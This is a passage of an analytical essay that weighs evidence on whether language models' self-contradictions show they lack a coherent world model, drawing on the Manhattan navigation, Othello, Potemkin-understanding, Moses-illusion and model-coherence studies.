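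The conclusion also depends on what counts as a model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, illustrated with the solar system. A look-up table gives memorised answers to fixed questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, and an orrery, which has moving parts, shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator can also show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier.

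Mitchell thinks language models may have something like an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system) when they keep track of who is doing what in a story, but she sees little evidence that they contain detailed simulators. She cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### The case for the argument

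The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of some set of things. The internal board in an ordinary chess program is an example, because the program updates it after every move. Under this definition, unstable answers are direct evidence that a chatbot lacks a world model. They are much weaker evidence under the looser definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which concerns a network's internal activity rather than its answers.

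Chess is the main example in the essay. ChatGPT correctly explained to Marcus that a queen can't jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game that a reader sent in. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to make illegal moves after only four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus explains that the training text contains many copies of the usual openings, so a chatbot can play them without keeping track of the board, but it makes mistakes later in the game, when most positions are new.

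The essay also mentions the American actor Harry Shearer, whom ChatGPT called British although his Wikipedia page lists his birthplace as Los Angeles. Marcus thinks ChatGPT's answer can change from one day to the next, depending on small details of the context.

*ChessBench* (2026) reports that a Claude Opus model chose a legal move only 8 per cent of the time, but 73 per cent when given a list of the legal moves. The paper, a weak source because it is credited to "Claude.ai", attributes the failures to a poor internal model of the board. Its figures suggest a second cause, because the model still failed 27 per cent of the time when it could choose from the list without knowing the board.

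Researchers can rarely check a model's whole picture of a subject by asking it ordinary questions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, therefore chose a small world, the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained neural networks from scratch on lists of turns, each preceded by a starting point and a destination, and never showed them a map. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers had randomly altered the distances, and a third from random walks.

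Given new pairs of places, the network trained on shortest routes produced a possible route 99 per cent of the time and the shortest one 97 per cent of the time. Nearly every turn the three networks predicted was legal, but that is a poor test of whether a network has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four whose columns are 1,000 discs high. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, without keeping any record of the board.

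The researchers devised two stricter tests. In the first, two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so a network with a correct map should allow the same turns from there on. In the second, the routes lead to different intersections, so the network should allow some series of turns after one route but not the other. The researchers also forced the networks off course. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached.

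| Network trained on | Same place recognised | Different places distinguished | Possible routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

A perfect map would score 1 on both tests. The fall from 99 to 69 per cent is even worse than it looks. The shortest routes in the training data had about 38 turns on average, so about two thirds of such routes would not have included any detour. The network therefore seems to have failed nearly every time a forced turn took it off its route. (Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes the experiment as blocking 1 per cent of the streets, but the researchers replaced turns and left the streets open.)

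Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. The maps included streets running in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass above others. To check whether random errors could have caused this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

However, the map they compared in this way came from the network trained on random walks, which coped almost perfectly with detours. Even when half the turns were replaced, it found a possible route 97 per cent of the time. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always make a system fragile.

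These networks were not chatbots, but the researchers also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 0.21 on recognising that two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" describes the same arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so any further statement should be equally acceptable after either.

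### Definitions without use

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar gap in models' grasp of concepts. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to produce the required rhyme when asked to use the scheme. It then correctly said that its words did not rhyme.

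The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined. The models failed 40 per cent of the time both when writing an example and when editing one. When deciding whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. The published rate for this last task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

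A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, halves all three rates to undo the doubling, but the paper says that only the first was doubled. The post is right about a more important weakness, which is that Mancoridis and colleagues assume people who can define a concept can also use it, without testing any people. Students often memorise a definition for an exam without being able to apply it.

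Another of their tests is closer to the argument from inconsistency. The researchers asked a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30 per cent. The reasoning models contradicted themselves much less often, about 2 per cent of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5 per cent for o3-mini.

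Reasoning did not help in every test. When models answered questions they had written themselves and then graded the answers, o3-mini contradicted itself more often than GPT-4o. The LessWrong post calls this puzzling, and Mancoridis and colleagues do not explain it.

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) reports that language models still judged the plausibility of events inconsistently after receiving explicit information about which concepts belong to which categories.

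### People contradict themselves too

People presumably have a model of the world, so if they also give incompatible answers, step 2 is too strong. In an example psychologists have studied since 1981, most people who are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people in the original study gave the expected wrong answer to 52.3 per cent of such questions, even though they had the relevant knowledge and had been warned that some questions might be unanswerable. When the statement began with "Moses" and people had to judge it true or false, the rate fell to 26.5 per cent. A change of wording therefore greatly affected people's answers too. With "Nixon" in place of "Moses", the illusion disappeared.

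Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four new experiments with 914 people in total. In one, 200 Americans chose answers from a list that always included the option "This question can't be answered in this form". The researchers later asked them directly for the relevant fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. Even on questions for which people knew that fact, 52 per cent of the answers showed the illusion.

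Carelessness alone doesn't explain this. In another experiment, some students could earn up to €12 for right answers and lost money for wrong ones. They fell for an average of 8.05 of 20 such questions, only 16 per cent fewer than the average of 9.58 for students who earned nothing extra.

One explanation is that people compare only part of a question with what they remember. Moses is similar enough to Noah that they answer from the rest of the question. Similarly, chatbots usually answer the car wash question from the short distance, and more than a quarter of the people surveyed also chose to walk. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a version of GPT-3 fell for questions like the one about Moses 72 per cent of the time.

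Defenders of the argument can reply that psychologists design these questions as traps, whereas the question about mammoths in December contains no false name. They can also argue that people make different kinds of mistakes from chatbots. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables. That person would get every haiku wrong in the same way, while a chatbot might define a haiku correctly and still write one incorrectly. Marcus notes that no experienced chess player would try to jump a queen over a knight.

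This reply has some force, but people in the Moses experiments also had the right fact and didn't use it, which is the pattern that Mancoridis and colleagues consider inhuman. A single contradiction therefore can't show that a system has no world model. Frequent contradictions across many kinds of task are better evidence, especially if people rarely make them.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A person who can add may still make a mistake in a long sum. People who give the Moses answer have the competence to answer correctly, as they show when asked the direct question.

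Language models can fail in the same way. In the number comparisons, probes often detected the right answer in the internal activity of models that gave the wrong one. Marcus mentions similar work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, who argue that a network can represent simple statements faithfully and still not report them faithfully. He expects the representations to become unreliable too as the statements grow more complex.

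Any failure can be explained away as a performance error. If someone says that a chatbot has a perfect map of Manhattan but has trouble consulting it, no number of bad routes would prove them wrong. The claim therefore needs evidence other than the failed answers, such as the chatbot using the same fact correctly in another task, or its mistakes disappearing when it can write out its reasoning.

Knowledge that a system doesn't use is also of limited value. Craik thought a model of reality should guide choices, and a representation that has no effect on a system's answers can't do that, however easily a probe can read it.

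### What the Othello networks learned

Much of the evidence that a network can learn a world model from sequences alone comes from the board game Othello, in which players place discs on 64 squares and turn over the discs they surround. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on 20 million games of random legal moves, presented only as lists of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", with no description of the board. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* reports that the trained network made illegal moves 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

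The researchers then trained probes that recovered the contents of each square from the network's activity with about 98 per cent accuracy. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls that this did not impress her at first, because simple probes had failed and the ones that worked were complex enough to calculate the board from a record of the moves.

Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, then found a way to make simple probes work. He trained them to detect whether a disc belonged to the player who had just moved, rather than whether it was black or white, and they were right 99.5 per cent of the time. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World*, Nanda also reports that when he changed the network's activity to represent a different board, the network made moves that were legal on the new board. It was therefore using this representation to choose its moves.

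In 2024, however, a group of students reported that the representation comes from many small rules, each covering a few squares. Under one rule, if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to a particular player. Some rules contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the right board. The students called this collection of rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics". Mitchell suspects that such a collection would not transfer to a ten-by-ten board.

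Vafa and colleagues tested two of the Othello networks with their stricter methods. The network trained on random games did well. The one trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board, and it broke down as soon as the researchers forced a different move. Yet the two networks had performed similarly on a probe and a check for legal moves. A network can therefore contain information about the board and still make inconsistent moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns that probes can make a world model look sounder than it is.

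The Othello studies are evidence that learning to predict the next token can produce a world model. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because a game with 64 squares and fixed rules is far simpler than the world. Marcus accepts the Othello result as the only solid one of its kind that he has seen. Mitchell mentions similar findings for chess and simple mazes, but concludes that there is no strong evidence of abstract world models in large language models.

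### How often do chatbots contradict themselves?

The best-known failures are a poor guide to how often chatbots contradict themselves (step 3). People share a screenshot when a chatbot says a mammoth was alive in December, but they have no reason to share a correct answer. If a chatbot answered a billion easy questions and got only one in a million wrong, there would still be a thousand failures to share.

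Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tried to count only real contradictions. They wrote 175 unambiguous questions. Each question either mattered a great deal or had an obvious good answer, so a model would be unlikely to choose at random between equally acceptable replies. Each model answered every question 20 times. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the replies into positions that no one could sincerely hold at the same time.

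The researchers calculated the entropy of the positions, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of replies that took position k. Raising e to the power of H gives the effective number of positions. This number is 1 if all 20 replies agree, about 1.2 if 19 agree and one does not, and 2 if they split evenly between two positions.

Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. Depending on the model, they took a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. The researchers also asked 20 short factual questions in three framings each, such as a promise of reward or a threat of punishment, and these models again did very well.

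Graham and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the models coherent, because they designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions. The test also mostly repeated identical questions, whereas many of the failures in earlier sections appeared when the wording or the task changed. For example, rewording often changed GPT-4.1's results on the obscure questions in SimpleQA, which were not chosen for producing viral answers.

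Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, also found large effects of context. They asked models to choose a pronoun for a person after a short text that should have made no difference. The pronoun used for someone else in that text became one of the best predictors of the model's choice. In 19 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the model, simple explanations such as repeating a pronoun could not account for the effect of context.

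So step 3 is true, but how often it applies depends heavily on the test, and also on the model's training. GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers every time Graham and colleagues asked "Who are you?". After further training on insecure code, it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself in 20 replies. That training also lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 16 points, so it had lost some ability as well as consistency.

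### Models that solve open problems

Some models from the families that made these mistakes have since done original mathematics. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. This long-standing conjecture in algebra concerned when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the result is extremely quick to verify and was highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Claude Fable 5 also recommended walking to the car wash in one of Opper's polls.

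The counterexample can't have come from the training text, since nobody had known of one, so it is good evidence against the claim that language models only memorise. It also shows that a family of models can make elementary mistakes about everyday life and still help solve a problem that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

Success in mathematics does not show that the model has one coherent picture of the world. A mathematical problem states its own rules, so the model has most of what it needs in its context, whereas the car wash question leaves out that the car has to be at the car wash. People also select which successes to report, just as they select which failures to share. Mathematicians can discard any number of wrong attempts if the right one is easy to check, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually gets one answer and acts on it.

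### Three possible conclusions

Someone who accepts that chatbots contradict themselves could draw at least three conclusions:

- **No world model at all.** Chatbots have learned which words go together and nothing that represents the things the words are about.
- **Many partial models.** They represent particular subjects fairly well, but these representations don't form one overall picture.
- **A good model, unreliably consulted.** They have a mostly coherent picture, but the wording, the context or their training sometimes prevents them from using it.

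*LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, a LessWrong post, argues that language models have many partial models of the world, which its author describes in a comment as "a bunch of fragments". People use partial models too. A biologist thinking about hormones, for example, doesn't calculate the movement of every atom. But according to the post, people are better at knowing which model to use and when. A commenter on the post favors another explanation, that post-training rewards a chatbot for attempting an answer. That would fit a chatbot that has a good model of the world but uses it badly.

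These conclusions lead to different predictions:

| Test | No world model | Many partial models | A good model, unreliably consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a fact that the system has wrong, in several different tasks | mistakes seldom match | mistakes match only in similar tasks | mistakes usually match |
| Change the internal representation of one fact | only similar wordings change | some related answers change | nearly all related answers change |
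| Allow more reasoning or remove distractions | little improvement | improvement within subjects, conflicts between them | most contradictions disappear |
| Introduce an unfamiliar situation | failure | success only where a partial model applies | success, apart from occasional slips |

The Othello network is hard to reconcile with a complete absence of world models, unless one defines a world model as strictly as Marcus does. When Nanda changed the network's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to match. The network is not a chatbot, but it learned in the same basic way, by predicting the next token.

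The evidence on mistakes favours the view that chatbots have partial models of the world. Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o repeated its mistakes across rewordings and languages but often not across substantially different tasks. The Manhattan networks' mistakes also fit a partial model better than a good map used carelessly, because when researchers added random errors to correct routes, the resulting map was far less damaged. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers tested only random errors, and someone who misreads a good map may make the same mistake every time.

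In other cases, chatbots seem to have a good model of the world but use it badly. Most chose correctly between walking and driving once the question stated that the car had to be there. In tests by Mancoridis and colleagues, reasoning models also rarely disagreed with their own examples. The same chatbot may therefore have a good model of some subjects but not others.

Mitchell thinks people probably also combine abstract models with rules of thumb. She suggests that our limited memory and speed force us to form compact models, while a large network can store an enormous number of separate rules. If she is right, a bigger network could become more accurate without becoming more coherent.

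Researchers could test the three conclusions more directly by changing a network's internal representation of the Carrow Head lighthouse so that it gives the height as 52 metres instead of 41. They could then ask how tall the tower is in feet, whether it is taller than its 44-metre neighbour, and how long its shadow is when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. If all the answers changed to fit 52 metres, the network would be using one representation for all of them. If only its answer for the height in metres changed, it would not be. The researchers would also need to check that the network could do these calculations when the question included the height.

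### Would a world model be enough for understanding?

Even a coherent world model might not amount to understanding. *Beyond World Models*, by Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi, argues this with three cases from philosophy, physics and mathematics. In the mathematical case, a person can check that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones without understanding the proof as a whole. A system could likewise represent each state and predict the next without grasping why the result holds.

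One of the paper's reviewers thought this argument was circular, because Gupta and Pruthi define a world model narrowly and then show that it leaves something out. A richer model might include the missing ideas. Gupta and Pruthi replied that if a world model may contain any idea, anything can count as one and the theory can't be tested. They also declined to define understanding, because philosophers have not agreed on a definition.

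Another reviewer asked whether a network that had learned to predict falling apples might already have learned the law of gravitation, but in a form people can't read. If so, predicting and understanding might differ partly in how a system expresses what it has learned. Accurate predictions alone wouldn't show whether the network had learned the law, because a set of heuristics can also predict well until the situation changes.

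Gupta and Pruthi also allow that AI systems might come to understand things without world models. If so, showing that a chatbot lacks a world model would not prove that it understands nothing. But one reviewer pointed out that all three cases concern a world model without understanding, and none shows the reverse.
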